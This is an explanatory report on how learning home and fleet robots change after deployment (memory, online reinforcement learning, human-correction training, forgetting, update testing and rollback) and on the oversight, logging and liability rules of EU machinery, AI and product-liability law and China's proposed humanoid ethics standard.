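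Memory changes the model's input without changing its parameters. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence announced short- and long-term memory for its models, meant for tasks that last more than ten minutes. If a home robot kept such a memory for weeks, it might store "pans go in the low drawer" and one day put a hot pan there, within a child's reach. A family can check and correct a memory written in words. If the robot stores images or lists of numbers, the family can delete an entry but can't easily tell how it will affect the robot's behavior.

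Further training changes the parameters, and it can happen on the robot itself. In Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026), the large model stays frozen while a small network learns to edit the action chunks that the large model proposes. The small network uses reinforcement learning, trying movements and repeating those that earn a reward, and it updates hundreds of times a second. With 15 minutes of practice data, the median time to plug in an Ethernet cable fell from 228 time steps to 66, compared with 146 for people operating the robot remotely. Because the robot had learned to move faster, a stopping distance measured before the practice might no longer hold.

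In a fleet, many robots send recordings to a central computer that trains one shared model. *SOP* (2026) describes such a system from the Chinese robot maker AgiBot. New parameters usually reach the robots within seconds or tens of seconds, and each robot switches to them between attempts at a task. In *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), 16 robots received a new version after every 50 training steps. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), cloud servers computed the movements for 96 robots. The robots could be running different versions at once, but every reply from the cloud included the version number, which an accident log should record.

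| Change | Who can see it | Who can undo it | How fast it spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | The owner, if the robot displays it in readable form | The owner, by deleting the entry | It stays on one robot unless the maker synchronises memories |
| Training on one robot | Anyone who compares its behaviour before and after | Whoever kept a copy of the earlier parameters | One robot, within minutes |
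| Fleet update | The developer, and owners if the developer tells them | The developer | The whole fleet, sometimes in under a minute |

Physical Intelligence lets customers upload data and fine-tune its hosted models, so the model that moves a robot's arms may be a customer's modified version of one that the company also updates. A useful version record would have to identify both the company's model version and the customer's changes.

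### How a correction becomes training data

A robot that only copies demonstrations makes small mistakes, which take it into situations that the demonstrations don't cover. An earlier remedy, DAgger, had a person supply the right action while software switched control back and forth between person and policy. People steer badly when a machine keeps ignoring them. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, therefore let the person decide who is in control:

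1. The policy runs until the person judges that it has entered an unsafe situation.
2. The person takes over and brings the machine back to safety without interruption.
3. The software records only this stretch, pairing what the policy observed with what the person did.
4. The person hands back control, and engineers later retrain the policy on the old and new data together.

Kelly and colleagues tested their method on steering a car between parked cars, starting with 10,000 recorded actions and adding up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, the policy learned faster and more steadily than with DAgger or plain copying. They warn that the method doesn't suit situations where a person can't recognise danger and react quickly. A child running towards a moving arm is one such situation.

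The recorded pair also leaves out what only the person knew. If the parent takes over because the pan is hot, the training example is a picture of a pan and a movement away from it. The picture doesn't show the heat, so the policy may learn to avoid all pans, or pans on that side of the table.

Physical Intelligence's method, RECAP, learns from the robot's own attempts as well. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, have people mark each attempt as a success or failure and sometimes take over. A second network, V, then learns to estimate the number of steps left until success as a negative number, with a large penalty for failure. Each action gets an "advantage":

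A = (reward over the next N steps) + V(after N steps) − V(now)

Each step earns a reward of −1. Suppose V, the estimate of how far the robot is from success, is 100 steps at first and 30 steps after the robot has taken 50 more. Then A = −50 − 30 + 100 = 20, so the robot has done better than expected. If A exceeds a threshold, the software adds the words "Advantage: positive" to the training example. Otherwise it adds "Advantage: negative". When the robot is working, its input includes the positive label, which steers it towards the better actions.

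| Task | Attempts per round | Result after two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300, without corrections | Success above 90%, and 50% more items folded per hour |
| Assembling boxes | 600 alone, 360 with corrections | Twice as many boxes per hour, after a drop in the first round |
| Folding one T-shirt with the collar up | 600, without corrections | 97% success |

On espresso making and more varied laundry, RECAP more than doubled the tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. But the reward depends only on time and success, so it doesn't discourage fast movement close to a person unless the people who mark the attempts treat that as a failure.

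RECAP gives every human correction the positive label, whatever V estimates. Amin and colleagues call this reasonable if experts always correct well, but they say even experts can't guarantee consistent quality. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics based on Simulations* (2022) points out that one person may act differently in the same situation, because people also act on what they remember. If one parent moves the pan to the stove and the other moves it to the sink, the robot may learn to do either. Inconsistent timing could be more dangerous. Suppose one operator takes over when the child is two metres away and another waits until she is half a metre away. The second operator's recordings then include the robot continuing its task at one metre, which may have a positive label because the robot was making good progress.

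The 2026 systems treat corrections differently. *SOP* ran HG-DAgger and RECAP continuously on ten two-armed robots. After three hours with HG-DAgger, the robots succeeded in 94% of attempts at restocking groceries, 96% at folding laundry and 98% at assembling boxes. Wang and colleagues trained one model on eight tasks with about 60 robot-hours of new data and reached an average score of 0.95. On the four longest tasks, such as making tea, the model scored 0.91, against 0.77 for their version of RECAP. In these long-task scores, a step that needed a second try earned half credit.

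Wang and colleagues' system credits a correction only if the attempt then succeeds. This avoids treating a bad correction as a good one, but it also penalises some good ones. If a parent stops a robot's swinging arms because of a child, and the table is left uncleared, the attempt counts as a failure. The software can't determine from that label alone whether the mistake was the swing or the stop.

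*Learning from Fleet Experience* describes a method that needs no corrections after the initial training. An operator only resets the scene and marks each attempt as a success or failure. After a failure, the software takes up to three seconds of observations from just before the attempt ended and finds the most similar stretches, typically ten, in the fleet's successful attempts. The model then trains on those stretches more often. With 96 robots, success at packaging phones rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. The model copies only attempts marked as successes, so operators would have to mark a dangerous attempt as a failure to keep the model from copying it, even if the robot finished the task.

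In any system that trains on takeovers, an intervention is therefore both a safety measure and a training example, and a frightened parent has no time to think about what the robot will learn from it. It would help to let the person act first and state afterwards whether the reason was danger, a mistake or a preference. Engineers could then keep emergency stops out of the training data until somebody has reviewed them.

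### What a robot can forget

Training on new material can erase old abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *RECALL* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model trained only on new recordings of recoveries from mistakes. The best version succeeded in 28.4% of simulated attempts overall, with 56.4% on tasks the new recordings didn't cover and 0.4% on tasks they did, so the training failed even on the tasks it targeted. Mixing in the old recordings preserved the old skills and improved the new ones.

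General knowledge can disappear too. In *TwinBrainVLA* (2026), researchers trained a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, only on robot movements. Its score on POPE, a test with yes-or-no questions about which objects are in a picture, fell from 88.87% to 0.04%. A score near zero on yes-or-no questions suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers, so it doesn't show how much the model could still recognise. Adding an equal amount of general picture questions to the training data didn't prevent the decline. *Actions as Language* (2025) is more positive about such mixing, but says that finding the right proportions takes many training runs and real-world tests.

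Updates can make a robot worse at following instructions, which is the loss that matters most to a supervisor. *MAPS* (2025) cites earlier work in which fine-tuned robot models became oversensitive to the background and to the wording of a request. After an update, a robot might respond to "put the pan down" but not to "set that down, please". Manufacturers should therefore test every new version on many wordings of "stop" and "leave it", including ones that worked before.

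Learning new tasks doesn't always make a model forget old ones. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found little forgetting when models learned one task after another by reinforcement learning, but removing any one of several conditions, including a large pretrained model, brought the forgetting back. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes forgetting as a central problem in reinforcement learning when the new goal is narrow, and reports that training a limited set of added parameters reduces it. Wang and colleagues froze the vision-language part of their model during online training for a similar reason. *SOP* leaves open how a fleet can keep learning new skills without losing old ones.

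### What tests of a new version can establish

If a robot fails with probability p on each independent run, it completes n runs without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a robot completes 300 runs without a dangerous event, the upper limit on the event's rate is 1%, the same as for replays of an accident. To show that the event happens in fewer than one task in 10,000, engineers need about 30,000 such runs, which take 2,500 hours at five minutes each. In principle, they have to start the count again after every update.

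Detecting a decline also takes many runs. Suppose the old version succeeds in 95% of attempts and the new one in 90%, which doubles the failures. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false finding, the number of runs per version is

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ = 0.95, p₂ = 0.90 and p̄ is their average, 0.925. This gives 435 runs per version, or 870 in total. At five minutes each, they would take 72.5 robot-hours, more than Wang and colleagues spent collecting data for their whole online training. The 98.3% success rate for phone packaging comes from two failures in 120 trials, and a true failure rate of about 5% could also produce that result.

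Engineers who try to save time by checking the results after each run and stopping when the new version looks better will too often stop on a lucky streak. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) presents a test that allows repeated checks, so obvious differences take fewer trials to detect than subtle ones. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends this approach to measures that are more informative than success or failure. In the kitchen example, such a measure could be the smallest distance between the pan and a dummy. *AnyRank* (2026) ranks several policies at once, concentrates trials on those that are hard to separate, and needs up to 50% fewer hardware trials than other rigorous methods.

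Simulation is much cheaper than real trials, but it can miss a difference that shows on a real arm, as it did when Chen and colleagues' policy skipped its written reasoning. *AnyRank* offers a sensible compromise. It can use prior information, possibly from a simulator, to decide which real trials to run first, and its limit on wrong rankings holds even if that information is wrong. Before relying on simulation alone, a manufacturer would have to run the same versions in simulation and on real robots and show that the results agree, including for accidents.

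### Controls, and what they cost

Phone makers already sign their software and release it in stages, and robot makers could do the same. Each version would have a signed record containing a fingerprint of its parameters, the version it came from, its training data and its test results. The robot would run only models with a valid signature. Nobody can test and sign a network that changes hundreds of times a second, so a robot that learns on the spot would have to practise in sessions, then freeze the updated network and use it only after it passes its tests. The robot would learn more slowly, so a family might wait a day for an improvement that it could have used at once.

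In a staged release, a few homes get the update first, ideally ones that have agreed to it. Suppose an update makes one task in 1,000 dangerous and each robot does 20 tasks a day. The update would cause about 200 dangerous events on the first day if it went to 10,000 homes, but only about two if it went to 100. Somebody would have to notice and report those events for the fault to be caught before the wider release. But the 100 homes would need 15 days to complete 30,000 tasks, and meanwhile the other homes would keep the old version's faults. The delay also weakens fleet learning, since *SOP* attributes much of its improvement to correcting the current policy promptly.

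Rollback means returning to an earlier version. Storing earlier versions is a small obstacle, since Wang and colleagues update only a part with 300 million parameters, which takes 0.6 GB per version at two bytes per parameter. Recordings made by the faulty version are a harder problem, because they stay in the shared training data and can bring the fault back. Engineers have to remove them, and they lose whatever else the fleet learned from those runs. Amin and colleagues start each round of training from the same pretrained model to avoid drift. This also gives engineers a known version to return to, but they have to train on all the task's data again each time.

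The functions that stop or slow the arms near people should stay outside the learning process, so that no update can alter them. The drawback is that when somebody is close, the robot can't use faster movements it has learned. Monitors, however, need to change with the policy. Suppose the robot used to clear a table in 60 seconds and now takes 30, but one day it stalls halfway through. At 30 seconds, when the table should be clear, a progress monitor set for the old speed would still show the robot as on schedule, because half the table is clear.

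A large enough change should require new approval, but "large enough" is hard to define. RECAP used 1,200 attempts to change how a robot folds a shirt, so neither the amount of data nor the number of altered parameters is a good measure. It makes more sense to measure behaviour, such as top speed near people, response to "stop", and the list of tasks the robot will attempt. European law has its own test of when a modification is substantial. Whatever the test, engineers should compare each version with the last approved version as well as its immediate predecessor, because ten updates that each lose half a percentage point can turn 95% success into 90%. Approval also delays repairs, and a manufacturer that has to wait months for it may leave a known fault in place.

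## What does European law require?

Companies that sell robots in the European Union will soon face legal rules on many of the records, displays and stops that engineers have so far added by choice. Most of these rules are in *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. A manufacturer has to assess a machine's risks, design the machine to meet the requirements in Annex III, and attach the CE marking. If the state of the art makes a requirement impossible to meet, the manufacturer only has to come as close to it as possible. This exception could matter a lot for robots that run on learned models, because some of the requirements are still research problems.

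### Does the regulation cover a home robot?

The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances intended for domestic use if they fall under EU rules on low-voltage or radio equipment. A robot with Wi-Fi is radio equipment, but the regulation doesn't define "household appliance", so it is unclear whether the robot is one. It does the work of an appliance when it clears a table and loads the dishwasher, but it creates hazards that a dishwasher doesn't when it drives around a home carrying hot pans.

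If the exclusion applies, the Radio Equipment Directive covers the robot's safety, but it has no rules comparable to the Machinery Regulation's on supervision, planned actions or decision logs. The same robot sold to a hotel would still have to meet the Machinery Regulation, so hotel staff would have more protection than a child at home. A company that sells one model to both markets would probably build it to the stricter rules.

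A smaller difficulty is that the definition of machinery covers linked parts joined together "for a specific application", while a general-purpose robot is meant to have no single application. A court could reasonably accept "household chores" as a specific application. A robot sold without its AI model also counts as machinery if it lacks only the software for an application that the manufacturer foresaw.

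### What the robot has to tell people

If the regulation covers the kitchen robot, section 1.1.6(g) requires the manufacturer, where relevant, to make sure that the robot tells its operators, in a form they can understand, which actions it is planning and the reasons for them. This requirement applies to machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic", a disputed term.

A screen that shows "Moving the pan to the counter because a child is near" would seem to satisfy the wording, even if that sentence had no influence on the arm. The section doesn't require the manufacturer to test whether a stated reason is the real one. The requirement is also weaker than a general duty to explain every action, because it is only one of several ergonomic principles that a manufacturer has to take into account when reducing the operator's fatigue and stress.

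An operator is anyone who installs, operates, adjusts, maintains, cleans, repairs or moves the machine. That includes a parent who tells the robot to clear the table. Their child is only an "exposed person", meaning anyone in the danger zone, so this section doesn't require the robot to communicate its plans to the child.

Section 1.1.6(e) adds the principle of "avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". Telling the parent in the manual to watch the robot throughout a 20-minute task would be hard to reconcile with this principle, and so would employing someone to watch one robot's video feed all day. Answering occasional alerts fits the principle better. The regulation also requires manufacturers to remove hazards first, then add protective measures, and only then warn users about what remains. A warning such as "Never leave the robot unattended" is therefore no substitute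 for a protective stop.

### What the robot has to record

Under section 1.1.9, a machine must be able to show at any time which installed software it needs to operate safely. It must also collect evidence of any intervention in its installed software, legitimate or not, and any change to that software or its configuration. The evidence requirement isn't limited to safety software, so an update to the task policy would have to be recorded. But it covers only software installed on the machine, so it may not cover a hosted model, which the provider could replace on its own servers without changing anything in the robot.

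Section 1.2.1 requires two logs. One covers "an intervention" and the versions of safety software uploaded after delivery, and the machine must keep this log for five years after the upload. Given section 1.1.9, "intervention" probably means tampering with the machine or altering its software. The log may not have to include a parent shouting "leave the pan", even though that is an intervention in the ordinary sense.

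The other log applies only to machines with self-evolving behaviour. It must keep data on the safety-related decisions of "software based safety systems" for one year after collection. In the kitchen, this would cover the software that measures the distance to the child and triggers a protective stop. It probably wouldn't cover the policy that chose to swing the pan to the left, because the regulation defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure, and the policy serves to clear the table. If the protective stop worked and the child was still burned, the log might contain nothing about the decision that led to the burn.

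This gives manufacturers a reason to keep safety functions out of the policy. If a company claims its policy has learned to keep the robot away from children, others could argue that the policy performs a safety function and should be logged. If a separate safety layer keeps the robot away from children instead, the company can choose whether to log the policy.

The size of the log depends on what counts as data on a decision. If the safety software checks for people 50 times a second and stores 100 bytes each time, a robot running eight hours a day produces 144 MB a day, or about 53 GB a year. If the log also has to include the compressed video from the four cameras the software used to make its decisions, it takes about 21 TB a year. The regulation doesn't specify whether the video is required.

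Both logs exist "exclusively" to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request. The Machinery Regulation therefore gives neither the family nor an independent investigator a right to see them. Authorities can also ask for the source code or programming logic if they need it to check compliance. But the regulation defines source code as written in a programming language and understandable to humans, and a neural network's parameters are neither. An authority that wants the parameters would have to argue that they are part of the "programming logic", or rely on its general power to request the information needed to demonstrate conformity.

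### Stopping and correcting the robot

Section 1.2.4.3 requires at least one emergency stop device. The device must be available in every operating mode and must stop the hazardous process as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks". Where necessary, it must also trigger or permit "safeguard movements". This seems to allow a robot to set down a hot pan, or a humanoid to crouch, before the power goes off.

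A machine needs no emergency stop if the device wouldn't reduce the risk, either because it wouldn't shorten the stopping time or because it wouldn't allow the special measures the danger calls for. Hand-held and hand-guided machines are also exempt. The maker of a two-legged robot might rely on the first exemption, since a humanoid that suddenly loses power can fall on somebody. The argument is weak if the robot can get into a safe posture before it loses power, because the section already provides for such movements.

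Other requirements apply more directly to the pan. Under section 1.2.1, nothing the machine is holding may fall or be ejected, and section 1.2.6 repeats this for a power cut or a lost network connection. A robot that depends on a hosted model must therefore keep hold of the pan when the Wi-Fi fails. Qualcomm said the Neura robot at Computex fell over because it had lost its connection. A humanoid that falls for that reason would seem to breach both the rule on held objects and the one on stability.

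For machines with self-evolving behaviour, section 1.2.1 also rules out actions beyond the machine's "defined task and movement space". This limit suits a robot that stacks boxes in a marked area, but it conflicts with the idea of a robot that does whatever people ask. If the manufacturer defines the task as "housework", the limit excludes very little. A list of 30 permitted chores restricts the robot more, but makes it less general than advertised.

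It must also be possible "at all times" to correct such a machine to maintain its safety. The regulation doesn't specify who must be able to make the correction or how quickly. Returning to an earlier version of the model or keeping a limit on the arm's speed might qualify. Retraining the policy takes too long, because it protects no one until it is finished.

Neither the operators of any machine nor the machine itself may change its settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, including during the learning phase. A robot that learns to move faster would need a fixed speed limit near people, or some other way to ensure that what it learns stays safe.

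### Supervising and operating it from a distance

A robot on wheels that carries out its own safety functions without constant help from an operator is "autonomous mobile machinery". Section 3.2.4 requires such a machine to have, where relevant, a supervisory function that lets a person remotely receive information and alerts and give limited orders. The machine must not be able to operate when this function is inactive.

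The definition refers to "remote non permanent surveillance", so the supervisor doesn't have to watch continuously. A parent in the garden with a phone app might qualify. But the information must give a "complete and accurate view" of the robot's operation, movement and position in its working area, and it must alert the supervisor to dangers that are present or about to arise. For a robot that works throughout a home, this could mean sending video from every room to the supervisor's phone. The robot would also have to stop safely when the connection to the app failed, for example without dropping a pan it was holding.

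The supervisor may only start the robot, stop it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. These actions are allowed only while the supervisor can see the robot's movement and working area, directly or by camera, and the robot's protective devices are working. These limits exclude 1X's remote sessions, in which an employee moves the robot's arms to finish a chore.

The regulation seems to allow such sessions under a different heading. It defines a "driver" as an operator responsible for the machine's movement, who may guide it by remote control. On this reading, the robot leaves autonomous mode when the employee takes over and becomes remote-controlled machinery. Other rules then apply:

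- The driver must be able to see well enough to operate the machine without endangering anyone.
- The machine must stop automatically if the driver loses control, if it detects a fault in a safety-related part, or if no validation signal arrives within a set time.
- Each operating mode must be clearly identifiable, and the selected mode must override every other control except the emergency stop.

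Help that falls between supervision and driving is harder to classify. Suppose the robot asks a remote employee whether a pan belongs in the sink or on the stove, and the employee answers "stove". The employee hasn't driven the robot, but has given it an order other than "start" or "stop". If the pan is hot, the answer could be defended as moving the robot to a safe state, but an answer about where to put clean cups could not. A strict reading of the limits would push companies towards full remote control, which takes more of the operator's time and may be no safer. A parent in the same room can answer both questions, since the limits apply only to the remote supervisory function.

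### Is a frozen model "self-evolving"?

Several of these duties depend on whether the robot has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic", a term that none of the regulation's 38 definitions covers. The term clearly applies to a robot that trains on its own experience in the kitchen. People disagree about whether it also applies to a robot whose model learned before delivery and hasn't changed since.

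The case for excluding frozen models rests mainly on the wording. "Evolving" ordinarily means changing over time, and a frozen model always responds to the same input with the same range of movements. Annex III also requires the manufacturer to assess hazards from an "intended evolution" of the behaviour during the machine's life, which a frozen model does not have.

The rules on "self-evolving behaviour" in Annex I of the EU Machinery Regulation arguably cover frozen models, which no longer learn once deployed. Annex I refers to such behaviour "using machine learning approaches", and a frozen model's behaviour did develop through machine learning before it was frozen. The purpose of the rules also supports this reading. One ground for requiring outside assessment of a type of machine is uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology, and a large model's movements in an unfamiliar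 kitchen are hard to predict even when the model is frozen. Excluding frozen models would also make the rules easy to avoid, since a company could deliver a frozen model and replace it with an updated one every night.

The narrow reading fits the word "self" better, because a robot that receives an update doesn't change itself. But the broad reading better fits the reasons for the rules, since a parent needs to know what a robot will do next just as much when its parameters are fixed. Memory makes the distinction harder to apply, because a robot with fixed parameters that stores "pans go in the low drawer" behaves differently the next day. That could count as partial self-evolution even on the narrow reading.

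| Requirement | Depends on "self-evolving" behaviour? |
|---|---|
| Communicating planned actions | Yes |
| Staying within the defined task and movement space | Yes |
| One-year log of safety decisions | Yes |
| Correction possible at all times | Yes |
| Outside assessment of built-in learned safety systems | Yes |
| Avoiding monitoring that needs lengthy concentration | No |
| Evidence of software changes and the five-year log | No |
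| Emergency stop | No |
| Supervisory function | No |

The outside assessment may be the most expensive of these. Annex I requires it for embedded systems with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to ensure a safety function. If a frozen network that detects children doesn't count as self-evolving, a manufacturer that builds one into its robot could generally certify the robot without an outside assessment.

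A robot must also be assessed again after a "substantial modification", but the definition is narrow. The manufacturer must not have foreseen or planned the change. The change must also create a new hazard or increase a risk, and make it necessary to add either guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or strength. If a hospital fine-tuned a robot to carry heavier trays and it then needed a counterweight to stay upright, the change would probably qualify, and the hospital would take on the manufacturer's duties. If the fine-tuning instead made the robot stop responding to "set that down, please", the change could be just as dangerous without meeting the definition. A manufacturer's own planned updates also fall outside the definition, but the manufacturer must still keep the machines it produces in line with the regulation.

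### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, was going to add further duties. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee such a system effectively, which includes understanding its limits, overriding its output and stopping it safely. These duties are closer to what the kitchen supervisor needs than the Machinery Regulation's requirement to keep logs for authorities.

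The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed how these duties apply to machinery by moving the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. It was published on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that the full set of high-risk duties applies directly to Section A products, such as toys and medical devices. For Section B products, such as cars and aircraft, the AI Act relies mainly on each sector's own laws to incorporate the requirements.

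Articles 12 and 14 therefore no longer apply directly to a robot that is high-risk only because it is machinery. Instead, the Commission must adopt delegated acts, which are rules it makes under powers given by the legislators, to add requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. These must reflect the following parts of the AI Act:

- Chapter III, Section 2, which includes risk management, data quality, logging, instructions, human oversight and accuracy
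- Article 17, on quality management
- Article 19, on how long providers keep logs
- Articles 72 and 73, on monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents

The new rules must apply by 2 August 2028 and provide a level of protection "consistent with" the AI Act. The European Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act within two months, and either can extend that period by another two, so the Commission has to finish well before the deadline. Until standards for AI in machinery exist, if a manufacturer follows the relevant AI Act standards, its AI is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements.

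The list does not include Article 26 of the AI Act, which requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Machinery Regulation mainly addresses manufacturers, importers and sellers. A warehouse operator might therefore receive a robot designed for human oversight but have no duty under either regulation to provide a competent overseer, although workplace safety law would still apply. This changes little in homes, because private users never had that duty.

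The delegated acts will also cover only AI that is high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act. The AI must be a product or a safety component of one, and the product must be of a kind that requires outside assessment. The kitchen robot's policy may meet the first condition, because the Omnibus counts an AI system as a safety component if its failure would endanger health or safety, even if its purpose is only convenience. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) take a similar approach. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) describes one of their examples, software that makes a household gas appliance more efficient. The software qualifies as a safety component because a fault could cause a fire or carbon monoxide poisoning. A policy that moves hot pans seems comparable.

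The dispute about frozen models also matters for the second condition. If a robot's learned systems aren't "self-evolving", and nothing else about the robot puts it in a category that requires outside assessment, its policy may not be high-risk under Article 6(1), in which case the new logging and oversight rules would not apply to it. If a robot does belong to a listed category, its manufacturer can't avoid the rules by choosing self-certification where the law offers it. Mondaq reports that, under the draft guidelines, this choice doesn't remove high-risk status.

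A home robot excluded from the Machinery Regulation as a household appliance could also avoid the AI Act's high-risk requirements. Radio equipment remains in Section A, where the Act applies directly. But the Omnibus does not count outside assessment required only because of risks such as radio interference, and manufacturers can generally certify the safety of radio equipment themselves.

Robots used for purposes listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as evaluating workers or recognising emotions, seem to remain covered by the Act, with duties starting on 2 December 2027. The exemption for Section B products applies only to systems classified as high-risk under Article 6(1), while Annex III systems are high-risk under Article 6(2). A warehouse robot that also rates workers' performance would therefore still need logging and human oversight under the Act, at least for the system that does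 the rating. Recital 42 of the Omnibus raises the main doubt, because it states that the AI Act's application to "those machines" should be limited and makes no exception for Annex III. The narrower exemption is still the better reading, because recitals help courts interpret a law but can't override its articles.

### Was the change a good idea?

The European Union says the main reason for the move is simplification. In Recital 42, it cites possible overlaps between the two laws and the specific nature of the machinery sector. A robot maker would have one set of requirements and could cover a bad distance sensor and a badly trained child detector in the same risk assessment. This is an advantage because the danger to a child depends on both.

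Recital 37 of the same text weakens the argument about overlap. It describes the AI Act's requirements as complementing product laws "without duplicating them", and lists three provisions that already let companies combine their paperwork. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, a Social Europe article by writers from the European Trade Union Confederation, makes a similar objection and attributes the change to sustained lobbying by parts of the machinery industry.

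They worry most that protections will weaken or disappear when the Commission rewrites them. They imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person and leaves no record of why. They argue that standards can help manufacturers during the transition but can't create a protection that the law doesn't contain. The Omnibus gives this concern some support, because requirements that "reflect" the AI Act need not repeat it, and nobody outside the Commission can yet compare the two line by line.

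But the union writers overstate the immediate loss when they describe machinery as left without AI-specific safeguards until August 2028. The AI Act's duties for AI in products had not yet started to apply, and the Omnibus postponed them to 2 August 2028 for Section A products as well. Machinery would have had the same wait if it had stayed in that section. The writers' claim that the Machinery Regulation contains no equivalent AI-specific obligations is fair for data quality and bias, but the regulation does require a log of safety decisions for self-evolving machines. Whether the forklift would have left such a record depends on whether its braking system counts as a self-evolving machine.

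The move could even improve the rules for robots. The Commission could use the delegated acts to define "self-evolving" or to require a log of the task policy's inputs and chosen movements. It could also require reports of serious incidents. The Machinery Regulation currently requires manufacturers to alert authorities only when they have reason to believe that a dangerous machine doesn't comply with the rules, so they wouldn't have to report a compliant robot that burned a child.

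### Compensation after an accident

A claim for damages may be the family's best way to get the robot's records. The new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, six weeks before the Machinery Regulation applies. It makes manufacturers liable for injuries caused by defective products, even if they were not careless, and it treats software as a product. If a hosted model is a defective component, its provider can be liable alongside the robot's maker. If the maker is outside the EU, the family can claim against the importer.

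The family still has to prove that the robot was defective, that the child was injured, and that the defect caused the injury. Under Article 9, once the family has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court has to protect trade secrets. It can also require the company to present the evidence in an accessible way, which would help if the evidence consisted of several terabytes of unlabelled numbers.

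Under Article 10, the court must presume that the robot was defective in any of these cases:

- The company fails to disclose the relevant evidence.
- The robot breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this type of harm.
- An obvious malfunction during normal or foreseeable use caused the injury.

If the gripper opens in mid-air and drops the pan, that is an obvious malfunction. It may not be one if the arm carries the pan smoothly over a child's head and burns her when she reaches up, because the arm was doing its task. In harder cases like this, the court must presume a defect, a causal link or both if the family shows that what it can't fully prove is at least likely and technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The directive's recitals mention AI in this context and state that claimants don't have to explain how the system works to show that proof is difficult. The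 company can rebut any of these presumptions.

Disclosure covers only evidence that exists. If the manufacturer kept the one-year safety log and nothing about the task policy, the court can't order it to produce the missing images and chunks. A company might also resist disclosing the log by arguing that it exists "exclusively" for authorities. That word seems more likely to limit the purpose of the recording duty than to prevent a court from ordering disclosure, but a court would have to decide. The family generally has three years to sue from when it knows, or should know, about the injury, the defect and who is responsible, but the manufacturer may delete the safety data after one year. A family that waits 18 months could lose evidence that the law had required the company to keep, so its lawyer should ask straight away for the records to be preserved.

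When a court decides whether a product is defective, it must consider the product's ability to keep learning after delivery. The manufacturer can't escape liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale if the defect came from software or updates within the manufacturer's control. This rule would cover a faulty fleet update, and probably a missing update that the robot needed to stay safe.

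Because it is a directive, each member state has to put it into national law, also by 9 December 2026. These national laws may differ. For example, states can choose whether manufacturers may defend themselves by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence could matter for a policy whose movements surprise even its developers. In a country that misses the deadline, the family can't rely on the directive directly against a private company. The courts there must interpret existing law in line with it as far as possible, but they can't invent a presumption that national law rules out.

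## What do other governments, standards bodies and researchers propose?

Chinese companies shipped the vast majority of the world's humanoids in 2025, according to Head Topics' *China Proposes First Mandatory Ethics Rules for Humanoid Robots*, so China's rules may shape robots used in other countries. Most of those rules are still voluntary or in draft.

### China's planned ethics standard

On 2 December 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology proposed nine mandatory national standards for humanoids, including one on ethical design. In its notice, *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026), the ministry (工业和信息化部) asks for comments by 9 December on whether to start work on the standards. The proposal is therefore at an earlier stage than draft rules, which is what some press reports called it. ABC Color's *China prepara límites al "acompañamiento emocional excesivo"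 de robots humanoides* (2026) reports that drafting will take 18 months. If drafting starts promptly, the texts should be ready around the middle of 2028, when the ISO standard for balancing robots and the EU's new AI rules for machinery are also due.

The state news agency's summary, Xinhua's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (2026), describes what the ethics standard would require:

- The robot keeps indicating that it is a robot for as long as it is switched on.
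- It carries a unique code that nobody can alter.
- It collects data only with informed consent, encrypts biometric data and protects privacy automatically in private settings.
- Data is deleted within set time limits, and scrapping a robot includes destroying everything stored on it.
- The user has to confirm any intimate physical contact, and can turn off the robot's emotional mode with one touch.
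- The robot must not encourage emotional dependence.

The standard would also cover accountability and, according to Global Times, define the responsibilities of developers, manufacturers, operators, regulators and recyclers. But Xinhua's summary mentions neither a log of the robot's decisions nor a way for a person to take over. An investigator could use the unalterable code to identify the robot that burned the child, but not to find out why its arm swung left. The one-touch control would change how affectionately the robot behaves, but would not stop its arm.

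The other eight standards may fill some of these gaps. One covers mechanical safety, where a requirement for a stop button would fit. ABC Color also lists one on "sistemas de registro", which could mean recording systems or registration.

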